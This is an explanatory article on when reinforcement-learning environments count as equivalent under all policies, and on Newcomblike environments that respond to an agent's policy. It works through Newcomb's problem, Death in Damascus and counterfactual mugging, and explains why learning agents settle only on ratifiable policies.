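# Environments that respond to an agent's policy, and what it means to compare environments under all policies

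## Agents, environments and the test of sameness under all policies

In decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward), an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a thermostat or a program. Its environment is whatever responds to those actions with something the agent can observe. The agent has access to its environment only through this exchange, so two environments are usually considered the same for an agent if no possible way of behaving would let it tell them apart.

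That answer assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, and that someone outside can give the agent any policy without changing the environment. Some decision problems violate the first assumption, and the second is doubtful for agents that are physically part of their world. But when both assumptions hold, the test requires much less than it seems to.

### Histories, policies and ordinary environments

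Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B. A player presses one button in each of two rounds, and each press pays either a coin or nothing. Button A pays with probability 1/2 in each round. Button B pays with probability 1/4, except that it pays with probability 3/4 in the second round if the player pressed B in the first and got nothing. We call this the primed machine because an unpaid first press of B primes the button.

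A history is the sequence of actions and observations, which include rewards, up to some time. If 1 stands for a coin and 0 for nothing, B0B1 is the history in which the player presses B, gets nothing, presses B again and gets a coin. The game has sixteen complete histories.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. Policies are stochastic in general, and deterministic when all these probabilities are 0 or 1, as in "press B, then press B again if it paid nothing, otherwise switch to A". The simplest deterministic policies ignore the observations and follow a fixed action sequence. This game has four such sequences: AA, AB, BA and BB. A full-support policy gives every action a positive probability after every history, for example by tossing a fair coin to choose each press.

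In an ordinary environment, the next observation depends only on the history and the action actually taken. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a map from a history to a distribution over actions, and an environment as a map from a history and an action to a distribution over "percepts", where a percept is an observation together with a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines policies the same way and calls the result of running a policy in an environment the history distribution. Both works build on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

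An environment can have a long memory, drift over time, or contain other people who learn from what the player does, and still be ordinary. Meulemans and colleagues include the policies of all the other agents in a game in one player's "personal environment", which that player can treat like any other environment. The definition excludes only environments that respond to the player's policy other than through the player's actions.

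When policy π meets environment μ, the probability of a two-round history is a product of four terms:

P(a₁o₁a₂o₂) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂)

Two of the four factors come from the policy and two from the environment. If π(h) is the product of the policy's factors and μ(h) is the product of the environment's, then P(h) = π(h) · μ(h). The formula has the same form for any number of rounds. For the fair-coin player at the primed machine, the history B0B1 has a policy factor of 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 and an environment factor of 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/16, so its probability is 9/64.

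The environment's factor is not the probability of the history, because it leaves out how likely the player was to press those buttons. The factors sum to 1 for each of the four action sequences, so over all sixteen histories they add up to 4. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) warns that an environment in this sense is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. Authors in this field therefore write the factor with a double bar, μ(o₁o₂ ‖ a₁a₂), meaning the probability of these observations if these actions are taken. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes it out as the same product of one-step probabilities.

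Most of reinforcement learning studies a special case, the Markov decision process, in which the agent observes a state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The primed machine is not a Markov decision process if the player sees only coins, because after an unpaid first press the chances of B depend on which button was pressed. Adding a lamp that shines whenever B is primed makes it a Markov decision process with two states, lit and dark. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) splits up the probability of a run as before, writing it as the probability of the starting state times a transition probability and a policy probability for every step.

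All these definitions rest on the Cartesian assumption, which says that agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and observations. The two-button machine fits this assumption because its only inputs are button presses and its only outputs are coins. The name refers to Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the assumption with a man playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only with the controller, so the game is effectively a function from button presses to pixels, and he never has to think of himself as part of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy.

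### The standard test

Two environments are the same for an agent if every policy gives the same distribution over histories in both. On a plain machine, A pays with probability 1/2 and B with probability 1/4, whatever has happened before. A player who always presses A can't distinguish this machine from the primed one, and neither can a player who tries B and switches to A when B pays nothing. A player who presses B twice can, as the four histories with that action sequence show.

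| History | Environment's factor, primed | Environment's factor, plain | Probability for the fair-coin player, primed | Probability for the fair-coin player, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| B1B0 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/64 | 3/64 |
| B0B1 | 9/16 | 3/16 | 9/64 | 3/64 |
| B0B0 | 3/16 | 9/16 | 3/64 | 9/64 |

The machines fail the test, then, although plenty of policies cannot separate them.

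Two machines can work differently inside and still be the same environment under this test. A third machine could draw a card in the morning for every situation that might come up, then pay according to the cards, whereas the primed machine makes its random draw at the moment of the press. The two machines' histories have the same distribution under every policy, so they are the same environment. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) applies this idea to designing efficient simulated worlds for testing AI agents, starting from the thought experiment of a brain in a vat that receives its sensations from a computer. The paper defines an "interface" as the collection of outcome distributions, one for each action sequence, regardless of who is acting. No agent, however clever, can distinguish two simulations that generate the same interface, so the designer can choose the one that is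 more efficient or easier to understand.

The result of the test does, however, depend heavily on what counts as an observation. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup apply the test to two starting states within one process, comparing the distributions of what follows for each action sequence. In one of their examples, the first state leads to either of two dead ends with probability 1/2 each, and the second state always leads to one of those dead ends. Both dead ends give a reward of 1 forever, so an observer needs to see the dead ends' names as well as the rewards to tell the starting states apart. Castro and colleagues consider distinguishing states by name too fine to be useful, because it would separate two identical halves of a process merely because their states are numbered differently. They replace the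 names of states with the names of groups of states, which brings the test close to bisimulation, a standard relation for merging states.

Castro and colleagues also let the player run only fixed action sequences, as does the interface of Rosas and colleagues. This tests sameness as strongly as ranging over all policies does, even though a fixed sequence cannot react to what it sees, because the product formula implies that two environments that agree under every fixed sequence also agree under every policy. Castro and colleagues conjecture that an analysis very similar to theirs would work for policies that do react, and leave it for future work.

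### Why one exploring policy is enough

Let μ and ν be two ordinary environments with the same finite sets of actions and observations, and let the number of rounds be finite. Then these four conditions are equivalent:

1. μ and ν give the same distribution over histories under every stochastic policy.
2. They do so under every deterministic policy.
3. They do so under every fixed action sequence.
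4. They do so under one single full-support policy.

The proof ties all four to a plainer statement, that μ(h) = ν(h) for every complete history h. Call this the equality of factors.

Condition 1 implies condition 2, and condition 2 implies condition 3, because deterministic policies are a kind of stochastic policy and fixed action sequences are a kind of deterministic policy. Now suppose condition 3 holds, and let h be any history. Under the fixed sequence of actions in h, the policy's factor for h is 1, so h has probability μ(h) in one environment and ν(h) in the other. These probabilities are equal by condition 3, so μ(h) = ν(h). Multiplying both sides by π(h) gives π(h) · μ(h) = π(h) · ν(h) for any policy π, so condition 1 holds.

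Condition 1 implies condition 4 because it covers every policy. For the converse, let u be the full-support policy under which the environments agree, so that u(h) · μ(h) = u(h) · ν(h) for every h. Each u(h) is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Dividing by u(h) gives μ(h) = ν(h) for every h, which completes the proof.

In the table above, for example, the fair-coin player meets B0B1 with probability 9/64 at the primed machine and 3/64 at the plain one. Dividing both by the policy's factor of 1/4 gives 9/16 and 3/16, which are the frequencies that a player who always presses B would find, so we can calculate them without observing that second player.

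Wyeth and Hutter use closely related maps for a different purpose. One combines a policy and an environment into a distribution over histories. Another recovers an environment from such a distribution by multiplying the conditional probabilities of each percept, and it requires every history to have positive probability. When they need a policy to supply the actions, they use one that chooses uniformly at random, as the fair coin did earlier.

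The division has to use the policy's own factors, step by step. Sorting the runs by which buttons the player pressed can give the wrong probabilities when the player reacts to the payouts. Suppose a player at the primed machine tosses a coin for the first press, then presses B with probability 9/10 after an unpaid B and with probability 1/10 after a paid one. A first press of B goes unpaid 75% of the time, but about 96% of this player's runs with the actions BB begin with an unpaid press, because the second press depends on the first outcome. The product formula avoids this error. B0B1 now has probability 1/2 · 3/4 · 9/10 · 3/4, or about 0.253, the policy's factor is 1/2 · 9/10 = 0.45, and the quotient is 9/16 as before.

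People who fit models to data have run into this problem. *Learning predictive state representations using non-blind policies* (Bowling, McCracken and colleagues, 2006) deals with models that describe a system purely by predictions of what an observer would see. Most earlier methods for learning these models needed data from a "blind" policy, one that picks its actions without regard to earlier observations. The paper gives two ways to lift that restriction, one for when the policy is known and one for when it is not.

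So "all policies" is a modest demand on ordinary environments. There are infinitely many stochastic policies for the two-button machine, but ten numbers describe the machine completely: the chance of a coin for each button in the first round, and for each button after each of the four possible first rounds. A policy only determines how often each number is used. A policy that explores everything uses all ten, so the other policies reveal nothing more.

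### What the result leaves out

The equivalence concerns exact distributions, and near-agreement is much less informative. If we measure the gap between two distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, the gap between the primed and the plain machine is 3/32 for the fair-coin player and 3/8, four times as large, for the player who always presses B. With two actions and T rounds, the gap under any policy can be up to 2ᵀ times the gap under the fair coin. For example, suppose one lock opens after one particular sequence of twenty presses and another never opens. The fair-coin player will open the first lock less than once in a million tries and would reasonably conclude that the two are the same, but someone who knows the code can tell them apart on the first attempt. Bowling and colleagues computed exploration policies that do react to observations,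 and these significantly reduced the data they needed for an accurate model. But even these policies have to collect data, and the proof doesn't establish how much.

A distribution over histories also describes many runs from the same start, but an agent that gets a single run sees only one history. If the first press of B permanently broke the machine, a full-support policy would still assign the right probabilities to both branches, but an agent in one branch would never learn what happens in the other.

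Some differences between environments don't show up under any policy. Suppose each machine could in principle jam, but a jam has probability zero in both, and their manuals describe different things happening afterwards. Every history containing a jam has an environment factor of zero in both machines, so the machines count as the same under the test. Full support would solve the problem of the player who never presses B, because the policy would try every action. It doesn't help here, because no action can make either machine jam. Meulemans and colleagues therefore leave conditional probabilities undefined after histories of probability zero.

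### The carry-over step

Getting from one exploring policy to all policies takes two steps. Division gives the environment's factor as it stood while the exploring policy was running. Multiplication, the carry-over step, uses that factor to calculate what would happen under another policy. For example, an observer who has watched only the fair-coin player can compute 9/64 ÷ 1/4 = 9/16 and predict that a player who always presses B will see B0B1 in nine runs out of sixteen. The prediction is correct because the machine's probabilities depend only on the buttons pressed and the coins paid so far, not on the rule that chose the buttons.

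The other half of the proof relies on the same step. Fixed action sequences can stand in for reactive policies only because the factor μ(h), measured while the player follows a fixed sequence, stays the same when the player reacts to observations. For ordinary environments, this is true by definition. It can fail in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor sets the payoffs according to its forecast of the player's policy, so a factor measured under one policy may be wrong for another.

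## Environments that respond to the policy itself

Suppose a company tests a self-driving car by letting it choose at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. On careful days the car has fewer accidents and somewhat longer journeys, and the company decides its cars should always drive carefully. Once thousands of them are on the road, everyone knows these cars rarely take risks, and some drivers start to cut them off or deny them right of way. Journeys take much longer than in the test, and part of the safety benefit disappears.

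*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) opens with this example and cites reports of people bullying timid autonomous cars on real roads. The company measured how traffic responds to careful driving while the car's policy was an even mix of two styles, then mistakenly used the result to predict what would happen under a policy of constant care. That would have worked if the other drivers had responded only to the car's manoeuvres.

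Bell and colleagues model such situations with a Newcomblike decision process (NDP), which is a Markov decision process with the policy as an extra input. It has finitely many states and actions, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and two functions whose values may be random:

- T(s, a, π), the next state after action a in state s
- R(s, a, s′, π), the reward for that step, which has to stay within fixed bounds

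Removing π from T and R gives an ordinary Markov decision process. A policy here gives action probabilities for every state, so the environment's response in one state may depend on what the agent would do in another. T and R also have values for actions that π never takes. An NDP for the careful car therefore specifies how traffic would respond if a car known for its caution drove aggressively once, even though a car following the policy never does.

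A game theorist might model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the company is a leader who commits to a strategy and the drivers are followers who then choose their best replies. An NDP doesn't assume that anyone chooses the best reply. Bell and colleagues consider this an advantage in traffic, because most people don't reason rationally about rare disasters such as crashes and have only a simplified picture of how the car drives. They also expect most real cases to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of a car's surroundings respond only to its movements.

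### Newcomb's problem

The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, and nothing if it expected two-boxing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between two principles of choice. The dominance principle favours taking both boxes, because that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, while the principle of maximising expected utility favours taking only the opaque box, because one-boxers nearly always find $1,000,000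 in it.

In the version of Bell and colleagues, the predictor forecasts the player's policy rather than the action, and the sums are smaller. If the player one-boxes with probability p, the payoffs are:

| Action | With probability p | With probability 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 15 | 5 |

The transparent box always contains 5, and the opaque box contains 10 with probability p. The odds would be the same if the predictor ran a copy of the player beforehand, with its own independent randomness, and filled the opaque box if the copy one-boxed.

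The probability p plays two roles here, and the puzzle becomes much clearer when they have separate names. The acting policy chooses the actions, and the read policy is the one to which the environment has responded. Let p be the acting policy's probability of one-boxing and q the read policy's. The opaque box adds 10q on average, whichever action the player takes. The transparent box adds 5 when the player takes both, which happens with probability 1 − p. The average payoff is therefore

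V(p, q) = 10q + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10q − 5p

| | Read policy: q = 0 | q = 1/2 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting policy: p = 0 | **5** | 10 | 15 |
| p = 1/2 | 2.5 | **7.5** | 12.5 |
| p = 1 | 0 | 5 | **10** |

Normally the acting policy and the read policy are the same, so only the bold diagonal entries occur, with values V(p, p) = 5 + 5p.

Holding q fixed gives an ordinary environment, called the induced environment, which corresponds to one column of the table. The payoff in each column falls as p rises, so two-boxing is the better action by 5 whatever the predictor has read. The payoff along the diagonal rises, so one-boxing is the best policy. These statements are compatible because an action changes only p, while a policy changes both p and q. Raising p from 0 to 1 lowers the payoff by 5, and raising q from 0 to 1 increases it by 10, so a player who switches to the one-boxing policy gains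 5.

The argument for careful driving has the same structure. Bell and colleagues compare two-boxing to a manoeuvre that lets other drivers cut in at no risk to themselves. On any given day, with the car's reputation fixed, this manoeuvre may well be the best choice. But a car that always makes it gets a reputation for letting other drivers cut in.

Newcomb's problem also shows that the carry-over step can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose an observer watches a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin, and records an average of 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, as in the middle column. Carrying these figures over to other policies, the observer would predict 5 for a committed one-boxer and 10 for a committed two-boxer, but the one-boxer gets 10 and the two-boxer gets 5. The coin-tossing player's policy has full support, yet more data from the same player would only make the observer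 more confident in the wrong ranking. Learning agents that estimate a value for each action have the same problem.

One-boxing is the best policy only because of how this predictor responds to the player's policy. Suppose instead that it fills the opaque box exactly when one-boxing is more likely than not. A player who one-boxes with probability p above 1/2 averages 15 − 5p, which is 10 for a committed one-boxer and 12.45 when p is 0.51. Lowering p towards 1/2 brings the average as close to 12.5 as the player likes, but at exactly 1/2 the box is empty and the average drops to 2.5, so there is no best policy. Bell and colleagues avoid this by working mainly with continuous NDPs, in which a small change to the policy makes only a small change to the response, and a best policy always exists. They argue that many realistic cases are continuous. Even an environment with access to an agent's source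 code may be unable to work out the exact action probabilities, but it can estimate them by running the code many times, and its response then varies smoothly with the policy.

### Death in Damascus and the timing of the coin toss

In a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1976), Death is coming for a traveller in Damascus, who can stay there or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen which city to visit by forecasting the traveller's policy, and the traveller survives only by being in the other city. Bell and colleagues give survival a reward of 10 and dying a reward of 0. If the traveller stays with probability p, Death goes to Damascus with probability p and to Aleppo otherwise.

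With p for the acting policy's probability of staying and q for the read policy's, the average reward is

V(p, q) = 10[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

On the diagonal this is 20p(1 − p), which is zero for a traveller who certainly stays or certainly flees and reaches its maximum of 5 only when p = 1/2. The even mix is therefore the only optimal policy. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, so randomising is never necessary there.

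But the value of 5 depends on when the coin toss happens. Suppose the traveller tosses the coin on Monday, adopts either "stay" or "flee" as a firm policy for Tuesday, and Death reads the policy on Monday night. Death then always reads a deterministic policy and is always in the right city, so the average reward falls to 0, even though the traveller still ends up in each city half of the time.

In an ordinary environment the timing would make no difference. The player can replace any stochastic policy with a lottery over deterministic ones by drawing an action in advance for every situation that might arise, using the policy's probabilities, and then following the resulting plan. The chance that the plan contains all the actions in a history h is the product of the policy's action probabilities along h, which is the policy's factor π(h). The environment's factor μ(h) doesn't depend on the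 policy, so the probability of h, π(h) · μ(h), is the same under the lottery as under the original policy. This argument fails for Death because his choice of city depends on whether he reads the policy's probabilities or the outcome of the draw.

The choice between these two readings comes up in performative reinforcement learning, which studies systems that change their surroundings once deployed, such as a traffic-routing system that shifts congestion from one road to another. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) lets a learner draw a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode. The environment then responds to the realised policy, the one drawn, and not to the mixture. Mandal notes that an environment that responded to the mixture would need a different definition, with a response for every mixture instead of one for every policy.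 Mandal also uses a two-argument value like the one above, which measures how well one policy would do in the environment that another has induced, so that the policy under evaluation "does not receive its own performative effect".

In Newcomb's problem, average payoffs can hide the difference between a predictor that reads the agent's policy and one that reads the result of a prior draw from it. If the predictor reads an even mix of one-boxing and two-boxing, the payoffs 0, 5, 10 and 15 each have probability 1/4. If it reads the result of the draw, the agent always gets 10 when the draw is to one-box and 5 when it is to two-box. The average is 7.5 in both cases, although the two environments produce quite different histories.

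### What an environment can read

An environment that responds to past actions is still ordinary, but whether an environment fits this description can depend on where a history begins. Suppose drivers know the careful cars only from having met them on the road. If a single history covers everything the fleet has ever done, the drivers respond to that history, and the environment is ordinary with a long memory. If each history covers a single trip by a single car, the drivers formed their opinions before the history began. Those opinions reflect the policy that all the cars share, so the description of the trip has to include the policy. A driver who read about the cars in the newspaper before the first one left the factory responds to the policy under either convention.

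NDPs allow the environment to respond to the agent's action probabilities. Bell and colleagues think this suits AI systems, because these systems can act at least pseudo-randomly and someone who knows their source code can predict the distribution from which they choose. They assume that the environment knows this distribution but not which action will be drawn from it. However, a computer's random numbers usually come from a deterministic calculation that starts from a number called the seed. If Death knows the program and the seed, he can work out which city the traveller will choose, and a traveller who chooses between the cities with equal probability gets 0 instead of 5.

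Small software details can decide which of these cases applies. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) run environments that build copies of the agent and observe what the copies do. They require two copies with the same training to act identically within a run of the program, which is possible for randomising agents if all copies read their random numbers from the same fixed list. In *Pseudo-visibility*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) warn that if copies instead share a generator that advances with every call, asking a copy for its action uses up a number, and the next call may produce a different action. In Damascus, a copy with the same fixed list would always reveal the traveller's destination. A copy that takes the next number from a shared generator would in effect toss a separate coin, and the traveller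 would survive half of the time.

Alexander and colleagues use such copies to ask what the agent would do in situations it isn't in. Their "extended environment" is a function that takes the whole agent and the history so far, and returns the next observation and reward. In their Tempting Button example, a button appears on a quarter of all turns. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. On the remaining turns there is no button and the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment computes whether the agent would have pushed a button if there had been one, and gives −1 if it would have and 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes averages +0.5. The best policy is therefore never to push, even though each push earns more than not pushing on that turn and has no later consequences.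 Four standard learning programs averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 per turn over 100,000 steps.

An NDP can already express this example, with one state for turns with a button and another for turns without. Alexander and colleagues describe NDPs as essentially the special case in which the imagined history differs from the real one only in its latest observation. Other extended environments change more of the history, such as one that rewards an agent for acting as it would have if every reward so far had been zero. According to Alexander and Pedersen, an NDP can query the agent's current policy at each step, while an extended environment can query how the agent would act after arbitrary training.

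The imagined history can even be one that the agent could never reach. Alexander and colleagues prove this with an environment that gives a single reward, before the agent has done anything. The reward is 1 if the agent would choose action a after a particular history that begins with action b, and 0 otherwise. One agent always chooses a. A second agent chooses a except after this history, when it would choose b. Both agents begin with a, so neither ever reaches the history where they differ. They would score the same in any ordinary environment, but in this one the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.

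To test how an agent would act on different paths, an environment needs a separate copy of the agent that it can run without the agent's knowledge. Resetting an ordinary environment between paths wouldn't give the same information, because the agent would remember the first path and might act differently on the second.

An environment with access to the agent's program can respond to more than the agent's behaviour. In another example from Alexander and colleagues, the environment builds a copy of the agent with half its learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly each new experience changes what the agent does, and rewards the agent for acting as the copy does. Such an environment could reward two programs differently even if they would act identically after every possible history, so knowing their policies would not be enough to predict the result. Decision theorists call a problem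 fair if programs with the same policy always get the same result.

### When a policy-dependent environment is ordinary after all

Some environments that contain a predictor are ordinary once their description leaves out how the predictor works. Suppose a table lists, for every deterministic policy, the probabilities of all the histories it may lead to. The table comes from an ordinary environment exactly when policies that choose the same actions in every history up to a given time also give the same distribution over histories up to that time.

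A "point" here means a place in a particular history, not a time on the clock. A policy fits a history if it prescribes every action in that history. Two policies can fit the same history and still differ in situations that the history never reaches. The criterion is that every history, complete or partial, has the same probability under every policy that fits it.

One half of the proof works as it did for fixed action sequences. Every deterministic policy that fits a history h contributes a factor of 1 to the probability of h, so in an ordinary environment h has probability μ(h) under all such policies.

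For the other half, suppose the criterion holds and let m(h) be the probability that all fitting policies give to h. We build an environment in which, after history h and action a, observation o has probability m(hao)/m(h), where hao is h followed by a and o. (If m(h) is zero, any probabilities will do.) A policy that fits h and then takes action a must see some observation next, so the values of m(hao) for the different observations add up to m(h), and the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying these probabilities along any history h gives m(h), because the other terms cancel, so this ordinary environment reproduces the whole table.

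Newcomb's problem passes this test. It has one decision and therefore two deterministic policies, which differ in the first action, so no history containing an action fits both. The corresponding ordinary environment pays 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. It could equally describe a machine that fills the opaque box after the player chooses, because an ordinary environment does not represent whether the money was already there.

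This agrees with Bell and colleagues' remark that a regular Markov decision process can model the usual versions of the problem, in which the predictor forecasts the action with some fixed accuracy and the player can't randomise unpredictably. If the forecast is right with probability r, one-boxing is worth 10r and two-boxing is worth 5 + 10(1 − r), so one-boxing is better whenever r is above 3/4. With the original sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

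Bell and colleagues' own version passes the criterion but still isn't ordinary, because their predictor also responds to stochastic policies. A player who one-boxes with probability p has probability p · p of one-boxing and getting 10. Dividing by the policy's factor p leaves p, whereas in an ordinary environment the quotient would be the same for every policy. Similarly, Death in Damascus, as a problem for deterministic policies, corresponds to an ordinary environment in which both cities are fatal. That environment doesn't show that a traveller who tosses a coin at the last moment could survive half of the time.

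Transparent Newcomb fails even for deterministic policies. Both boxes are now transparent, and the player looks before choosing. The small box still contains 5. The predictor puts 10 in the large box if it predicts that the player would take only that box on seeing it full. With a perfect predictor, the four deterministic policies do as follows.

| On seeing the large box full | On seeing it empty | What the player sees | Payoff |
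|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full | 10 |
| Take one | Take both | Full | 10 |
| Take both | Take one | Empty | 0 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | 5 |

If entering the room counts as a first action with no alternative, all four policies are consistent with the history "enter, see a full box". But this history has probability 1 under two of them and probability 0 under the other two. In an ordinary environment its probability would be the same under all four, because the players have all taken the same action so far. If the predictor is only 99% accurate, the probabilities still differ, at 0.99 and 0.01. They are equal only if the predictor does no better than chance.

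Counterfactual mugging is another environment that responds to the policy itself. In Vladimir Nesov's essay *Counterfactual Mugging*, a perfectly trustworthy being called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the player $10,000 only if the player would have paid the $100 after tails. A policy of paying therefore earns $4,950 on average, while a policy of refusing earns nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, however, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit in any future that is still possible.

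The history "heads, receive $10,000" violates the criterion. It contains no decision, so both policies are consistent with it, but its probability is 1/2 if the player would pay on tails and 0 if the player would refuse. This example also shows why policies have to be compared along each history, not up to a point in time. The coin lands heads half of the time under both policies, and the probabilities differ only at Omega's payment. By then the moment for paying on tails has passed, so comparing the policies only up to the time when they first differ on any history would not reveal the violation.

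Counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem have similar average payoffs. If p is the acting policy's probability of paying, q is the read policy's, and Omega rewards the player on heads with probability q, then V(p, q) = 5,000q − 50p. As in Newcomb's problem, the value falls with p and rises faster with q, so refusing is better for any fixed q, yet paying is the best policy. But in Newcomb's problem the history that ends in the payoff includes the player's choice, so an ordinary environment can make the payoff depend on it, whereas in counterfactual mugging Omega pays out in a history where the player has made no choice. Turning counterfactual mugging into an ordinary environment requires adding something to the problem, such as an infinite reward for any player whose actions contradict the forecast.

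## What learning agents settle on when the environment reads their policy

A player who knows how Newcomb's predictor works can calculate the average payoff of every policy and pick the best. Most learning programs have no such description of their environment. They try actions, record the rewards and come to favour the actions that have led to high rewards. This finds an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process under fairly mild conditions, but Bell and colleagues show that in a Newcomblike decision process it may lead to a policy far from the best, or to no settled policy at all.

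### How a value-based learner works

A value-based learner keeps a table, Q, with one entry for every state and action. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the learner takes that action in that state. Suppose it takes action a in state s, gets reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning, the best-known method, then updates the entry to a weighted average:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·)]

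Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest entry for the new state. For problems with a single state, Bell and colleagues normally set γ to 0, so each entry is a running average of the rewards the action has brought.

The learner also needs a rule for turning the table into a policy. With probability 1 − ε, an epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest entry, and otherwise it picks one of the other actions at random. A softmax learner gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where β is the temperature. It chooses almost evenly when β is high, and nearly always takes the action with the highest entry when β is low. Both kinds of learner usually lower ε or β over time, so they explore less as they learn more.

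In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing whatever policy the predictor has read. A softmax learner with accurate estimates at temperature β therefore one-boxes with probability 1/(1 + e^(5/β)). At a temperature of 5, this probability is 27% and the learner's average reward is 6.34. At a temperature of 1, the probability is 0.7% and the average reward is 5.03. Lowering the temperature makes the learner follow its estimates more closely, which reduces its average reward even though the estimates are correct.

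### Ratifiable policies

Let q_π(s, a) be the true value of taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on, when the environment has responded to π throughout. A policy π is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest q_π. The term comes from ratificationism, the view in decision theory that a decision is rational only if it leads to acts that still look best to an agent who knows it has made that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act.

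| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Average reward | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box | 5 | Always one-box | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Stay half of the time | 5 | The same | 5 |
| Coordination game | Always a; always b; a one time in three | 2; 1; 2/3 | Always a | 2 |
| Near-even problem | Always the first action | −24 | First action 50.5% of the time | 0.5025 |

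In the coordination game, the agent gets 2 if it and another player both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. The other player draws its action from the agent's policy. If that policy chooses a with probability p, then a has expected reward 2p and b has expected reward 1 − p. These are equal when p = 1/3, which makes that policy ratifiable. The average reward, 2p² + (1 − p)², is also lowest at p = 1/3, so a ratifiable policy can be the worst policy.

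In the near-even problem, both actions lose 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability that the agent takes the first action. The first action also pays 1 more than the second. The best policy is close to an even mix, which keeps the loss small. But the first action looks better whatever p is, and an agent that always takes it gains the extra 1 but loses 25.

Bell and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a learner can converge only to a policy that is strongly ratifiable, at least in the states it keeps visiting. Its estimates must become accurate whenever its policy converges, and it must become greedy in the limit, meaning that it eventually takes almost only the actions with the highest estimates. Such a learner can't converge to a policy that regularly takes an action worth less than another, because its estimates would eventually reflect the difference and it would stop taking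 the worse action. Q-learning meets the first condition in any continuous NDP, given suitable learning rates, if it tries every action infinitely often. The proof also covers learners that use a neural network instead of a table, as long as the network's estimates become accurate.

A learner that stops exploring satisfies only a weaker condition. A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes in a state have the same value, however good the other actions may be. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing. Suppose a learner in Newcomb's problem tries two-boxing and gets 5, then has some luck with one-boxing, commits to it and never explores again. It will keep getting 10 and never find out that two-boxing would now give it 15. In the near-even problem, stopping exploration wouldn't lead the learner to settle on the best policy, because that policy mixes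 two actions of unequal value and so isn't even weakly ratifiable.

Every continuous NDP has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. In the case of one state and two actions, let g(p) be how much more the first action is worth than the second when the policy takes the first with probability p. If g(1) is at least 0, always taking the first action is ratifiable. If g(0) is at most 0, always taking the second is. Otherwise g(0) is positive and g(1) is negative, so g, being continuous, equals zero at some p in between. Both actions are equally good at that p, so the policy is ratifiable.

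For larger problems, Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. They map each policy π to the set of policies that use only the best actions according to q_π. This set is never empty and contains every mixture of its members, and in a continuous NDP the map has a closed graph, so the theorem applies. It guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set, which is what strong ratifiability means.

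If the environment's response doesn't vary continuously with the policy, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to Damascus whenever the traveller is at least 50% likely to stay there, and to Aleppo otherwise. Any traveller who is at least 50% likely to stay would do better to flee, and any other traveller would do better to stay. The even mix is still the best policy, with an average of 5, but it isn't ratifiable.

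### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In the original Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is the even mix. An epsilon-greedy learner whose exploration fades but never stops is always close to a deterministic policy, so it can't converge.

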